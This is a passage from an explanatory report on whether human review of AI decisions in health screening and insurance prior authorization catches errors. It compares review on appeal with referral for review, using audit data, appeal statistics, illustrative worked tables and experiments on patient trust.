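Dropping the check for everyone else still carries some risk. *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) found that DERM detected 96.1% of malignant lesions. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so the software would miss about two cancers for every 1,000 people referred. The paper also found that patients and clinicians strongly resisted a process with no dermatologist. The four-site evaluation found no patients who had returned within six months because the second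 read had wrongly discharged them, but six months is short for a slow-growing cancer.

Most of the UK has been slower to automate retinal screening. Scotland has used older, rule-based software to grade photographs from diabetic patients since 2011, while the other UK screening programs rely on human graders. The UK National Screening Committee first reviewed automated grading in 2021 and does not currently recommend it (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). It opened a new consultation on the evidence in May 2026.

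### How far the evidence applies to insurance refusals

The case for skipping some human checks in screening is that they rarely find anything. Radiologists found cancer in 0.02% of the scans tagged as normal in PRAIM, while the federal audit of Medicare Advantage found that 13% of denied requests met the coverage rules. At that rate, the earlier example works out to a little over four hours of review per corrected refusal, compared with about 170 hours per cancer found in PRAIM. The audit did not measure software errors directly, but the gap is too large for that to matter, so PRAIM's results do not support letting software refuse treatment without human review.

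Decision referral automates only the most confident negatives, and an insurer's most confident refusals may be wrong much less than 13% of the time. To show this, the insurer would have to establish the right answer in a large number of cases, which is much harder than in screening. A biopsy can show that a tumor is malignant whatever anyone decided about the scan. If an insurer refuses a back operation, the patient may get worse or recover without it, and neither outcome shows whether the plan covered the operation. The best available test is to have independent doctors reread the file, and they may disagree with one another.

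This affects how companies build the software as well as how they evaluate it. Vara trained its models partly on biopsy results and used later scans to confirm which women had been healthy. An insurer that trains a model on its own past decisions, as CVS did, has no such check, so the model can look accurate while repeating old mistakes.

The consequences of a mistake differ too. A woman whose tumor is missed will usually be invited to another screening in about two years, which is a weak safeguard, but a patient who accepts a wrong refusal may never get another review.

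England's approach to DERM would apply to insurance more easily than its results would. An insurer that wanted to automate some refusals could first have doctors review all of them and independent experts judge the disagreements. It could then keep human review for patient groups with too few cases to measure. In most US states with laws on the subject, the insurer would still need a clinician to make refusals based on medical necessity.

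The safety net could also work in insurance. After a doctor refuses a request, a second program could compare it with similar requests that independent reviewers had approved and prompt the doctor to look again. UnitedHealthcare discussed a similar program, but its model would have flagged requests that resembled ones patients had appealed. PRAIM's radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts they saw, even though they gained nothing by it, and an insurer's doctors might reject many more.

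## Human review only when the patient appeals

Screening programs that skip human checks decide in advance which negative results no human will read. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving that choice to the people affected, with human review only when they appeal. The paper borrows this idea from the courts, where one judge tries a case and a higher court hears it only if the losing side appeals.

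A patient, relative, doctor or insurer could request the review, which would normally go to a team inside the organization that uses the software. Cohen and colleagues mainly have in mind scarce resources such as organs, ventilators and hospital beds. In US insurance, many state laws already require a clinician to make refusals based on medical necessity, so appeals come on top of that review. Insurance is still the best place to test the proposal, because insurers record how many people contest a refusal when it is left up to them.

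### Reasons to keep humans out of the first decision

Cohen and colleagues expect only some people to appeal, so the most obvious advantage is lower cost. They compare their design with one in which a human checks every AI decision. Referral for review already skips the approvals, so switching from it to review on appeal would save less than that comparison suggests. Some of the cost also moves to doctors and hospitals. Weinreb and Landon cite a study in which appealing denied claims cost these providers about half of the revenue at stake.

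An appeal can also bring in facts that the software never had, and developers can use those facts to improve it. KFF points out that some refusals are reversed because the original request lacked documents. But other patients have nothing new to add and need someone to read the existing file. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General audit behind the 13% figure, found that insurers had wrongly denied some requests for lack of records that were already in the file.

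Cohen and colleagues argue that appeals give patients a voice, using fertility treatment as their example. If software ranks the embryos and finds none suitable, a young couple who can afford another cycle may accept this and try again, while a woman with few eggs left may want an embryologist to take a second look. This is the best case for the proposal, because the patient can estimate how much depends on the answer better than the software can. Review on appeal does almost nothing for rule-out results, because patients must know they have been refused before they can appeal.

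The remaining argument is that humans can make first decisions worse. They are less consistent than algorithms and can be swayed by irrelevant information. The finding that the radiologists became no more accurate when they saw AI predictions gives this some support. The argument is weaker against referral for review, where the human can only turn a refusal into an approval. The people who decide appeals have the same failings, and they usually hear from only one side.

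Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that little evidence directly compared ways of involving humans, and hoped their proposal would encourage more research. Experiments since then have mostly measured people's preferences. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a fictional loan process. A right to contest the decision made the process seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did.

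Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, found a different order of preference among 1,919 American job seekers choosing between hypothetical hiring systems. Having a human make the final decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points, and a right to human review after a rejection raised it by 16. The effect of the right to review was about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. Job seekers may value an appeal for reasons other than correcting errors, or they may doubt that it would work.

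Neither experiment involved healthcare or counted mistakes. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned real refusals to referral or appeal and compared how many wrong refusals went uncorrected.

### The kidney patient in Hawaii

An algorithm that ranks patients for a donated kidney may take into account the distance between donor and recipient. Hawaii is so far from the mainland that an organ takes unusually long to arrive. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer on appeal could decide that this justifies a different outcome for a patient there. Psychologists call such a fact a "broken-leg cue", meaning one that can be decisive but is too rare for a formula to include. The term comes from Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a professor will go to the movies. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict otherwise.

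Living in Hawaii is not a very good example of a rare fact, because it is true of every kidney patient in the state. Once one appeal has exposed the problem, it would be better to change the algorithm than to make each patient appeal. The argument is stronger for circumstances that are unique to one patient. Even then, the patient may never learn that a kidney went to someone else, and surgeons can't delay the transplant while a panel deliberates, so an appeal would have to concern the patient's place on the list.

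Appeals are easy in the American heart transplant system, which ranks patients by fixed rules rather than AI. A hospital can request an exception for a patient it thinks is sicker than the rules suggest. The patient moves up the list at once, and a regional board reviews the request afterward. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) examined requests for 11,508 patients. The boards approved 96.9% of requests, and 26% of the patients received a heart before the board received the paperwork.

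The board later denied the requests of 174 of those transplanted patients. Ahn and colleagues had full matching records for 163 of them and estimated that the hearts they received could have gone to 11,374 other candidates. Each heart can go to only one person, so most of those candidates would have missed out anyway, but each time some other patient lost a place without a hearing.

Exceptions now account for 30% to 40% of heart transplant listings, which suggests they are not reserved for rare cases that the standard criteria miss. Patients listed by exception are also less likely to die while waiting than those who meet the standard criteria, so hospitals are probably requesting too many exceptions. *Fair is fair* describes a similar problem with livers, where extra points for patients with liver cancer helped raise the median priority score. When a resource is scarce, the benefit of making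 appeals easier has to be weighed against the harm to patients who are passed over as a result.

### Three choices borrowed from the courts

Cohen and colleagues would have the reviewer's deference to AI depend on the question, as an appeal court's deference to a trial judge does. Appeal courts decide questions of law afresh, but they usually overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, because the trial judge saw the witnesses. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues would have the reviewer overrule the AI on whether a spot on an X-ray needs another look only for clear error, since the AI may be better at judging this. They would have the reviewer decide afresh whether the model is unfair or leaves something out.

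On this reasoning, an insurer's software deserves little deference. It uses no witness testimony and has the same file as the reviewer, or less. In the chest pain example, it had only a code for acid reflux.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes the evidence needed to open a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision. Opening a review should require little evidence, because a patient can rarely prove that a model is wrong before anyone has examined its decision. She might, however, be able to show that its prediction was uncertain.

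Courts can also send all appeals of one kind to specialist judges, as the US does with patents, or hear similar cases together. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that existing review procedures were designed to catch human errors, which differ from software errors because software can repeat one mistake in thousands of cases. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that measured patients' medical need by the cost of their care. It recommended too little help for Black patients, whose care tended to cost less at the same level of need. A reviewer might see nothing unusual in one patient's file but could notice the pattern across hundreds.

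In a small example from the inspector general's audit, one insurer's system had picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapy clinic, so the clinic appeared to be outside the network and the insurer refused to pay $108. The insurer found the fault only after the auditors asked for the file, and said it might have affected 163 other payment requests. Fixing such a fault can help people who never appealed if the insurer reopens their cases. But pooled appeals can reveal a pattern only among people who appeal. If the patients harmed by a fault rarely appeal, reviewing a random sample of refusals is more likely to expose it.

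The last choice is how easy to make an appeal. Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers could choose which appeals to hear, as the US Supreme Court does with most of its cases, or that organizations could charge a fee or penalize frivolous appeals. If organizations worry that only well-resourced people will appeal, they could instead provide free assistants, or even pay people who win. The heart data support limiting appeals more, while the insurance data strongly support making them easier.

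### How many refusals people contest

The table compares three sets of records with a survey. The two Medicare rows come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), and the data for HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, come from its *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The survey, the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, covered 4,589 privately insured working-age adults.

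| Refusals | Contested | Fully or partly reversed, of those contested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare Advantage, requests before treatment, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, requests before treatment, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| HealthCare.gov, in-network claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% |
| Survey of privately insured adults, 2025 | About half | 30% of contested refusals before treatment; another quarter won approval for different care |

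The survey's figure of "about half" is so much higher partly because it counts people rather than claims, and people may remember the denials that mattered to them and forget the rest. A phone complaint may also have counted as a challenge. HealthCare.gov insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims, many for administrative reasons, and recorded about 263,000 formal appeals.

Appeal and reversal rates also vary between Medicare Advantage insurers. People appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser reversed 51.0% of its appealed denials, and Centene reversed 95.5%. At an insurer with a success rate like Centene's, a fee to deter frivolous appeals would mostly deter valid ones.

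### What successful appeals reveal about the other refusals

Suppose Medicare Advantage insurers refuse 1,000 requests. At the 2024 rates, people appeal 115 of them and win 93. Assume for simplicity that every appeal reaches the right answer, so 93 of the appealed refusals were wrong and 22 were correct. The other 885 refusals could be mostly right or mostly wrong, and all three rows below fit the published rates.

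| Wrong refusals among the 1,000 | Share of wrong refusals appealed | Share of correct refusals appealed | Wrong refusals nobody appealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130 | 72% | 2.5% | 37 |
| 500 | 19% | 4.4% | 407 |
| 807 | 11.5% | 11.5% | 714 |

The bottom row applies the 80.7% success rate to every denial, which would be right only if people appealed at random. The top row uses the audit's 13%, but its assumption about who appeals is probably too optimistic. Advisory Board (2022) reports that insurers reversed only about 3% of the prior authorization denials in the audit. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, about 10 in every 100 denials were wrong but not reversed, which is roughly three-quarters of all wrong denials. Some reversals didn't come from appeals. For example, one insurer approved a Botox treatment for incontinence only after the auditors asked for the file.

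### How many wrong refusals would remain

In an earlier example, 200 of 2,000 refusals were wrong, and reviewers who spent 20 minutes on each refusal caught 60% of the wrong ones. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that humans review a refusal only when the patient appeals. They spend 40 minutes on each appeal and, with the patient's help, catch 80% of the wrong refusals they see. Patients appeal 5% of the correct refusals.

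| | Referral for review | Appeal, if patients contest 20% of wrong refusals | Appeal, if patients contest 75% of wrong refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases reviewed | 2,000 | 130 | 240 |
| Staff time | 667 hours | 87 hours | 160 hours |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 120 | 32 | 120 |
| Wrong refusals left | 80 | 168 | 80 |
| Staff time per correction | 5.6 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

In the right-hand column, review on appeal corrects as many mistakes as referral in a quarter of the staff time, which is the result Cohen and colleagues hope for. In the middle column, each correction still takes little staff time, but more than twice as many patients are left with a wrong refusal as under referral. If patients contest a share *a* of wrong refusals and reviewers catch a share *t* of those, appeal matches referral only when *a* × *t* is at least as large as the share that referral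 catches. At HealthCare.gov's appeal rate, 2,000 refusals would lead to about six appeals, which could correct at most six of the 200 mistakes.

These rates come from a system in which a clinician has usually already reviewed refusals based on medical necessity. If software refused requests without human review, more refusals might be wrong and patients who knew this might appeal more often, but nobody has measured by how much.

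Appeals can also be slow. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, nearly 80% of people who had received a decision after challenging a prior authorization denial said they had waited two weeks or more. For someone in a nursing facility, that can be too long. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department, the judge in the UnitedHealth case let the plaintiffs sue before finishing Medicare's appeals process because the delay could irreparably harm many patients.

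### Who appeals and who doesn't

Many people don't know that they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal a refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. People who had not challenged a refusal told the Commonwealth Fund that they doubted an appeal would help or that they had the right to one, or that they didn't know whom to contact.

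Low-income patients were the most likely to have a claim denied and the least likely to have the denial contested in Michal Horný and Alex Hoagland's analysis of 51,299 denied claims of privately insured adults from 2017 to 2019 (Medical Economics, 2025). About 48% of denials were reversed for households earning under $50,000, compared with 52% for those earning over $100,000 (Danford, 2025, *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows*). This modest gap adds to the difference in how often claims are denied.

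HealthExec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed* also reports that minority patients contested denials less often than white patients, and that a reversal saved an average of $136. A worker who loses pay while on hold may reasonably give up on $136. But the mistaken denial then stands, and an insurer that reviews only appealed denials won't find it.

Patients also depend on their doctors and hospitals to argue for them. Weinreb and Landon found that insurers initially denied 13.6% of spending on professional services from doctors and other clinicians who treat many poor patients, compared with 9.2% for other clinicians. Those who treat many poor patients then recovered 46.2% of what insurers had denied, while the others recovered 51.3%. The pattern was reversed for outpatient hospital care, where hospitals that serve many poor patients recovered more.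 Understaffed billing departments may explain part of the gap in professional services, but differences in the care or the paperwork could too.

### Free help and automatic escalation

Some states already offer free help like the assistants that Cohen and colleagues propose. The Affordable Care Act funded state programs that help patients challenge insurers, and these programs recovered more than $18 million in their first year. That figure doesn't show how much patients would have won without help. Federal funding has since ended, but 31 states and the District of Columbia still have such programs, which can help only the patients who find them.

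When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, so patients don't need to know they have a right to that review. Patients with HealthCare.gov plans have to request it, and they did so for about 4% of the appeals they lost. Some of the remaining appeals weren't eligible, because federal rules limit independent review to refusals based on medical necessity.

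Escalating every first refusal to a human reviewer would be the same as referral for review. As a compromise, insurers could escalate only the refusals that could cause serious harm and have people review the rest only on appeal. They could also escalate refusals for groups of patients who seldom appeal, though they would have to keep measuring which groups those are.

### Appeals written by AI

Amy Smith won her liver transplant with help from a company that uses AI to write appeal letters. Such tools could raise appeal rates more than leaflets about patients' rights, because they save hours of work for people without a lawyer or a persistent doctor to help them. They could also overwhelm reviewers. Medicare Advantage insurers handled about 470,000 appeals in 2024, and would have received more than two million if patients had contested half of all denials.

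In the worked example, 1,000 appeals at 40 minutes each would take as long as reviewing all 2,000 refusals at 20 minutes each, so review on appeal saves no staff time once half of the refused patients appeal. It saves time largely because many patients don't appeal, and the remedies that make it fairer also increase the staff time it takes.

Courts already face a similar surge in filings from people using generative AI, according to Alston & Bird's *Insurance Insights* (2026), which also reports that the Michigan Supreme Court has used AI software since 2025 to help review applications for leave to appeal. Quality is also a problem. Insurify's *Clean Look, Costly Flaws* cites a database of more than 1,300 cases in which judges reprimanded someone for misusing AI, nearly triple the total six months earlier. A medical appeal that cites an invented study could be denied even if the request deserved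 approval.

Insurers will be tempted to have software read the appeal letters too. One program could then refuse the treatment, a second write the appeal, and a third summarize it for a reviewer who reads only the summary. It would be safer to let software grant appeals but not reject them. If a letter supplies a missing physical therapy record, the software could approve the treatment immediately, leaving reviewers more time for the remaining appeals.

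## Whether human review changes patient satisfaction and trust

A woman whose insurer refuses to pay for her knee operation can be unhappy with the answer and still think the insurer treated her fairly. She can also trust the doctor who reviewed her file and appeal anyway, because she has a new scan to send. Researchers therefore ask separately about satisfaction with the outcome, perceived fairness, trust and willingness to complain. When treatment is refused, having a human decide seems to increase patients' satisfaction only a little, and their trust by more. But most of the evidence comes from people imagining a decision, and very little of it concerns a refusal that software proposed and a human confirmed.

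### A kidney refused by a person or by an app

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, asked North American adults to imagine being the patient in short stories about medical decisions. They recruited 743 people, of whom 478 passed the attention checks. Each of the 478 rated two or three stories, giving 1,191 responses.

In one story, the patient has trouble reading and sees dark patches. Either a "human healthcare professional" or an "AI healthcare app" scans the back of the eyes, completes a checklist of symptoms and reports that the patient does or doesn't have macular deterioration, a serious eye disease. Two other stories were about diagnosing skin cancer and an anxiety disorder. Of the last two, one was about whether the patient received a donated kidney and the other about whether the patient received a ventilator. Only the decision-maker and the outcome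 changed between versions of a story.

Formosa and colleagues counted the lack of a diagnosis as a negative outcome because it left the patient's symptoms unexplained. One participant saw it differently and felt fairly treated "because they said I didn't have that disease". The results therefore apply better to someone with unexplained symptoms than to a woman with a clear mammogram.

In each cell of the table, the first number is the average rating when a human decided and the second is the average when the AI did. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

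| Rating (human / AI) | Resource withheld | No diagnosis | Resource given | Diagnosis made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1–5) | 2.77 / 2.69 | 3.34 / 3.00* | 3.57 / 3.55 | 3.53 / 3.34 |
| Respectful treatment (1–5) | 3.06 / 2.80 | 3.55 / 3.14* | 3.55 / 3.37 | 3.69 / 3.39* |
| Trust in the decision-maker (1–5) | 3.23 / 2.70* | 3.55 / 2.93* | 3.63 / 3.14* | 3.69 / 3.23* |
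| Feeling dehumanized (1–5, lower is better) | 3.01 / 3.52* | 2.78 / 3.26* | 2.62 / 3.31* | 2.50 / 3.17* |
| Appropriate decision-maker (1–7) | 4.61 / 3.66* | 5.28 / 3.84* | 4.92 / 4.28* | 5.45 / 4.55* |

People who imagined being refused a kidney or ventilator were about equally dissatisfied whether a human or an AI had refused it. Satisfaction was 0.80 points higher when a human gave them the resource than when a human refused it, ten times the difference between a human refusal and an AI refusal. Trust depended at least as much on who made the decision as on the outcome. People trusted a human who refused them 0.53 points more than an AI that refused them, and trusted an AI that gave them the resource 0.44 points more than an AI that refused them.

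Satisfaction and a sense of dignity could move in opposite directions. People whom the AI granted a kidney or ventilator were much more satisfied than those whom a human refused one (3.55 against 2.77), but they felt more dehumanized (3.31 against 3.01).

When people received no diagnosis, they were more satisfied if a human rather than an AI had examined them, and they rated the human better on every other measure too. Formosa and colleagues conclude that who decides matters more in diagnosis, while the outcome matters more in allocating scarce resources. This is plausible because patients with symptoms want to be taken seriously, while those waiting for a ventilator mainly want to get one.

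But the contrast is less certain than the significance asterisks suggest. Each type of resource decision had only about 120 responses, so the 0.08-point gap in satisfaction has a margin of error of about 0.26 points either way. The true advantage of a human refusal could be zero or as large as the 0.34 points measured for missing diagnoses. The experiment shows that any effect of having a human refuse is small compared with the effect of the refusal itself, but it doesn't rule out an effect on satisfaction.

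Participants' comments help explain the ratings. The most common complaint about AI refusals was that software shouldn't be making the decision. "A real doctor should determine that, not an app," one person wrote. Participants also complained about human refusals, and one felt "treated as a number in an equation". Insurance reviewers usually apply written criteria to patients they never meet, so their refusals may leave some patients feeling the same way.

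### A refusal that a human has confirmed

Formosa and colleagues suggest that a healthcare provider could have a human review every negative AI decision and communicate it to the patient, but they warn that this might cancel out any efficiency gained by using AI. Their experiment did not measure staff time, and the insurer in the earlier example still saved half of its staff time while referring a fifth of its requests. The warning is fair in the kidney story, however, because giving a kidney to one of 100 candidates means 99 negative decisions.

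The experiment by Formosa and colleagues also doesn't test whether their suggestion would help. It compared a human deciding alone with an AI deciding alone. Under referral for review, the patient would hear that software did not approve the request and that a doctor then refused it. The patient might trust this as much as a purely human refusal, or might suspect that the doctor had just agreed with the machine. Formosa and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study reactions to humans and AI working together.

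Their numbers allow a rough estimate of how review could affect satisfaction. If the reviewer confirms the refusal and the patient reacts as if a human had made it alone, satisfaction rises from 2.69 to 2.77. If the reviewer overturns it, satisfaction rises to about 3.57. In the earlier example, reviewers overturned 120 of 2,000 refusals, so these reversals would raise average satisfaction across all the patients by only about 0.05 points. An insurer that judged its reviewers by average satisfaction would therefore see almost no effect from the 120 reversals, even though those patients got their treatment.

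### What customers feel after a rejection

Research on businesses comes closer to testing whether human oversight helps. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of how people react when a company accepts or rejects their applications for things like loans and memberships. The researchers randomly told participants that either an algorithm or an employee had made the decision. People liked the company less if an algorithm had accepted them than if an employee had. After a rejection, it mattered less who had decided.

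According to Rotterdam School of Management (2022), where two of the researchers worked, the explanation is that people like to take credit for good news. They feel special when an employee approves them, but like a number when an algorithm does. After bad news they protect their self-esteem by blaming whoever decided, and a program is as easy to blame as a person. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms* describes customers as "equally unhappy" with humans and machines after bad news, but the paper's own summary reports only that the difference between reactions to humans and algorithms is smaller for unfavorable decisions.

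One of the ten studies examined passive oversight, in which an algorithm decides and a human monitors it. People reacted less warmly to an acceptance made this way than to one made by a human. The study did not test oversight of rejections, so it doesn't show how a patient would react to a refusal that a doctor had confirmed.

If these results applied to healthcare, referral for review would have humans deliver the bad news and leave the good news to software, even though customers missed the human most when the news was good. An insurer interested only in goodwill might instead have its staff phone patients with approvals. But in Formosa's experiment, the human advantage in trust was about the same whether the patient received the kidney or ventilator (0.49 points) or didn't (0.53). Admission to a country club, the subject of one of Yalcin's studies, probably reflects a person's standing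 more than approval for a CT scan does.

Choi and Chao, in *For Me or Against Me*, found that participants accepted unfavorable decisions more readily from an AI they presumed to be fair than from a human. Much may depend on what people suspect about the human. One participant in Formosa's study, which used stories about ordinary healthcare professionals, complained that doctors are "often financially motivated". An insurance reviewer works for the company that saves money by refusing coverage, so a patient may well trust that reviewer less than those professionals.

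The reviewer's qualifications may matter more than the statement that a human took part. Yurrita and colleagues' loan experiment, described earlier, found no evidence that human oversight made the process seem fairer. In a later experiment with 223 people, also led by Yurrita, the human decision-maker's profile affected how able and honest people thought that person was, which in turn affected how fair the decision seemed. A refusal letter that names an orthopedic surgeon as the reviewer may be more reassuring than one that mentions only "human review".

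Fairness ratings also depend heavily on whether people got what they wanted. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), researchers randomly told participants that an algorithm had passed or failed them. Those told they had failed rated the process one point less fair on a seven-point scale. Telling participants that the algorithm's error rates were very biased had a smaller effect. Low fairness ratings from refused patients are therefore weak evidence that an insurer's process is unfair.

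These effects depend on patients knowing that software was involved. Yalcin and colleagues found that people who weren't told who had made a decision assumed it was a human. A patient whose refusal letter doesn't mention AI will probably assume that a doctor read the file, whether or not one did. Laws that require insurers to disclose their use of AI remove that assumption, and human review could then restore trust that patients lost when they learned AI was involved.

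### Whether the doctor judges first

When patients know that a doctor used AI, they seem to care how it was used. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, 2026) describes two experiments in which members of the German public imagined four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions, the AI only highlighted features in images of the patient's retina. In others, it also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed before making the final decision.

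In the experiment with 489 people, trust in the decision averaged 5.00 on a seven-point scale when the AI suggested a diagnosis and 5.37 when it only highlighted features. People also thought the doctor less trustworthy when the AI suggested a diagnosis, and worried more that their individual circumstances would be overlooked. Their willingness to follow the medical advice averaged 5.42 when the AI suggested a diagnosis and 5.62 when it didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

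The other experiment had 570 participants and varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. The loss of trust appeared when the doctor looked at the output alongside the images, but not when the doctor had first made an independent assessment. In their comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would influence the doctor.

That worry is reasonable, but judging first protects less than patients seem to think, since Agudo's participants often dropped correct answers once they saw the machine's wrong one. An insurer could gain patients' trust by truthfully telling them that its doctors assess every file before seeing the software's conclusion, while those doctors still made nearly as many mistakes as if they had seen it first.

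The visits in these experiments ended in a diagnosis and medical advice, not a refusal, and the stories left out whether the doctor and the AI agreed. The experiments support having doctors make an independent judgment first as a way to keep patients' trust, but they don't show how patients would feel if that judgment was a refusal.

### Blame after something goes wrong

Cambridge Judge Business School describes 2026 research by Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues on injuries that medical care causes, such as when a diagnostic tool misreads an image and delays treatment. People held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to say they would take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a doctor was. These findings concern blame after harm, which is different from trust before a decision.

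A companion study varied how closely the doctor worked with the AI. In one arrangement, the AI did the main work and the doctor provided limited oversight. In another, the doctor reviewed or built on the AI's output. In the closest collaboration, the doctor made an independent assessment and integrated the AI's input into it. This last arrangement led people to hold the hospital significantly less responsible and made them less likely to say they would complain.

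A doctor who signs refusals in batches would provide limited oversight at best. If patients learned this, the doctor's signature would probably do little to reduce their anger. But the research concerned injuries in hospitals rather than refusals by insurers, and a patient may blame an insurer for refusing treatment even if nobody made a mistake.

The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) reports that consumers forgave errors by marketing algorithms more readily than errors by humans. They were also less negative about a company if it used technology to supervise the algorithm. These findings may not apply to healthcare, because a delayed diagnosis is a much more serious error than an offensive advertisement. People probably also expect a doctor to be responsible for a patient in a way that nobody is responsible for an advertisement.

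Citeline's *Who is Responsible For AI Gone Wrong* reports a survey of more than 1,000 endoscopy patients worldwide, most of whom agreed that hospitals and the doctors performing the procedure are responsible for mistakes by devices that use AI. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a research review, found that unclear responsibility for errors made patients distrust AI. Patients also wanted a way to object to an AI's judgment and have it corrected. A named reviewer gives patients someone to hold responsible, but this helps them little if they can't reach that person.

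Patients may also hope to change the reviewer's mind. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people prefer human reviewers because they seem easier to influence than software. People with a stronger desire for control had a stronger preference for human review. Under referral for review, patients usually have no contact with the reviewer before the refusal, so they can't try to persuade them. An appeal comes closer to satisfying that wish because it lets patients argue their case.

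### When reassurance discourages appeals

Hospitals may welcome fewer complaints, but in insurance, wrong refusals are often discovered through complaints. If patients appeal less often because a doctor has supposedly checked the decision, some of the mistakes that human review fails to correct could go unnoticed.

In the earlier example, 200 of the 2,000 refusals were wrong. Suppose that patients normally contest 20% of wrong refusals, that hearing about a doctor's review halves this to 10%, and that appeals correct 80% of the wrong refusals patients contest. All these numbers are invented, including the halving.

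| First review by a doctor | Corrected by that review | Corrected on appeal | Wrong refusals left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 32 | 168 |
| Five seconds per refusal | 2 | 16 | 182 |
| 20 minutes per refusal | 120 | 6 | 74 |

In this example, careful review is far better than no review, even though it discourages some appeals. The five-second review is worse than none because the patients it reassures stop looking for the mistakes it misses. A review this brief does net harm if it lowers the appeal rate for wrong refusals by more than about one percentage point.

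No published experiment appears to have measured how human review affects real appeals. The effect may be small, since many patients never consider appealing a refusal. A detailed explanation from a careful reviewer could also increase successful appeals by telling patients which document is missing. Still, an insurer that reports fewer complaints after introducing human review should have to show that its decisions also improved.

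### Accuracy against a human presence

Some experiments measure how much people value human involvement compared with other things by asking them to choose between AI systems before any decision is made. *The algorithm will see you now* (Wadley) describes a survey of 3,000 American adults in December 2024, published in *JAMA Network Open*. Participants repeatedly chose between two imaginary medical visits in which AI helped with the diagnosis. Each evaluated 12 visits, giving 36,000 observations. The visits differed in six features, including the AI's accuracy, whether a clinician was present and who had approved the system.

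A clinician's presence increased the likelihood that people would choose a visit by 18.4%. AI performance at or above the level of medical specialists increased it by up to 32.5%, the largest effect of any feature. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration or another trusted body also increased it, as did training the AI on representative data.

The two percentages don't show how much accuracy people would generally give up for human involvement. The effect of accuracy depends on how far apart the researchers set the best and worst systems, and a smaller difference would probably have mattered less. The clinician was also part of the visit, while an insurance reviewer is a stranger who works elsewhere. People in the study chose a visit before they knew its result, whereas a patient who has been refused is reacting to bad news and usually had no choice of process. Nicholson Price, who co-wrote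 the study, warns that clinicians won't always have the time or skill to oversee the AI for each patient.

Other studies also found that accuracy mattered a great deal. *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* reports an American experiment in which 52.9% of participants chose a human doctor and 47.1% an AI clinic. Hearing from their doctor that the AI was proven more accurate than human specialists raised participants' odds of choosing it by 48%.

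Kühne and Jacobsen, in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, surveyed 3,030 people in Germany about AI in hospitals. The system's reliability explained up to 10.5% of the variation in their attitudes, its transparency up to 4%, and its independence from humans only up to 1.3%. People still preferred AI that worked with humans to AI that worked alone. Most of the variation was unexplained, so people's attitudes differ for reasons that have little to do with the system's design.

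Acceptance and fairness need separate questions because human involvement can affect them differently. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a British experiment on visas and parking permits. Greater human involvement tended to make people accept AI more but had less effect on how fair they thought the process was. Accuracy and an appeals system raised both. Human involvement did little to make up for an inaccurate system. For parking permits that left officials a lot of discretion, people preferred less human involvement, perhaps because they feared favoritism.

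For an insurer, these results suggest that a human reviewer is a poor substitute for accurate software, both in the public's view and in practice. But people who rank accuracy above human involvement may still want both, and careful review is one way to make decisions more accurate.

Public opinion is also a reason for caution about removing human readers from screening. Formosa and colleagues cite a survey in which a representative sample of the Dutch population did not support AI reading mammograms alone, though it showed some support for AI as a backup to human readers. The breast screening trials can measure how many cancers AI would miss if it read alone, but they can't show whether women would keep attending.

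In one survey, 65.8% of American adults had low trust in their healthcare system to use AI responsibly (Malcom, *Adults don’t trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm*). People with more trust in their healthcare system overall were more likely to believe it would protect them from harm by AI. Many patients may therefore judge a human reviewer by what they already think of the reviewer's employer.

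Attitudes are also changing. DHInsights reports that in an Ohio State University survey, support for AI fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. Formosa and colleagues submitted their paper in November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few of their participants could have had much experience of AI making decisions about them. The gap between human and AI ratings may now be larger or smaller.

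### Asking patients who have really been refused

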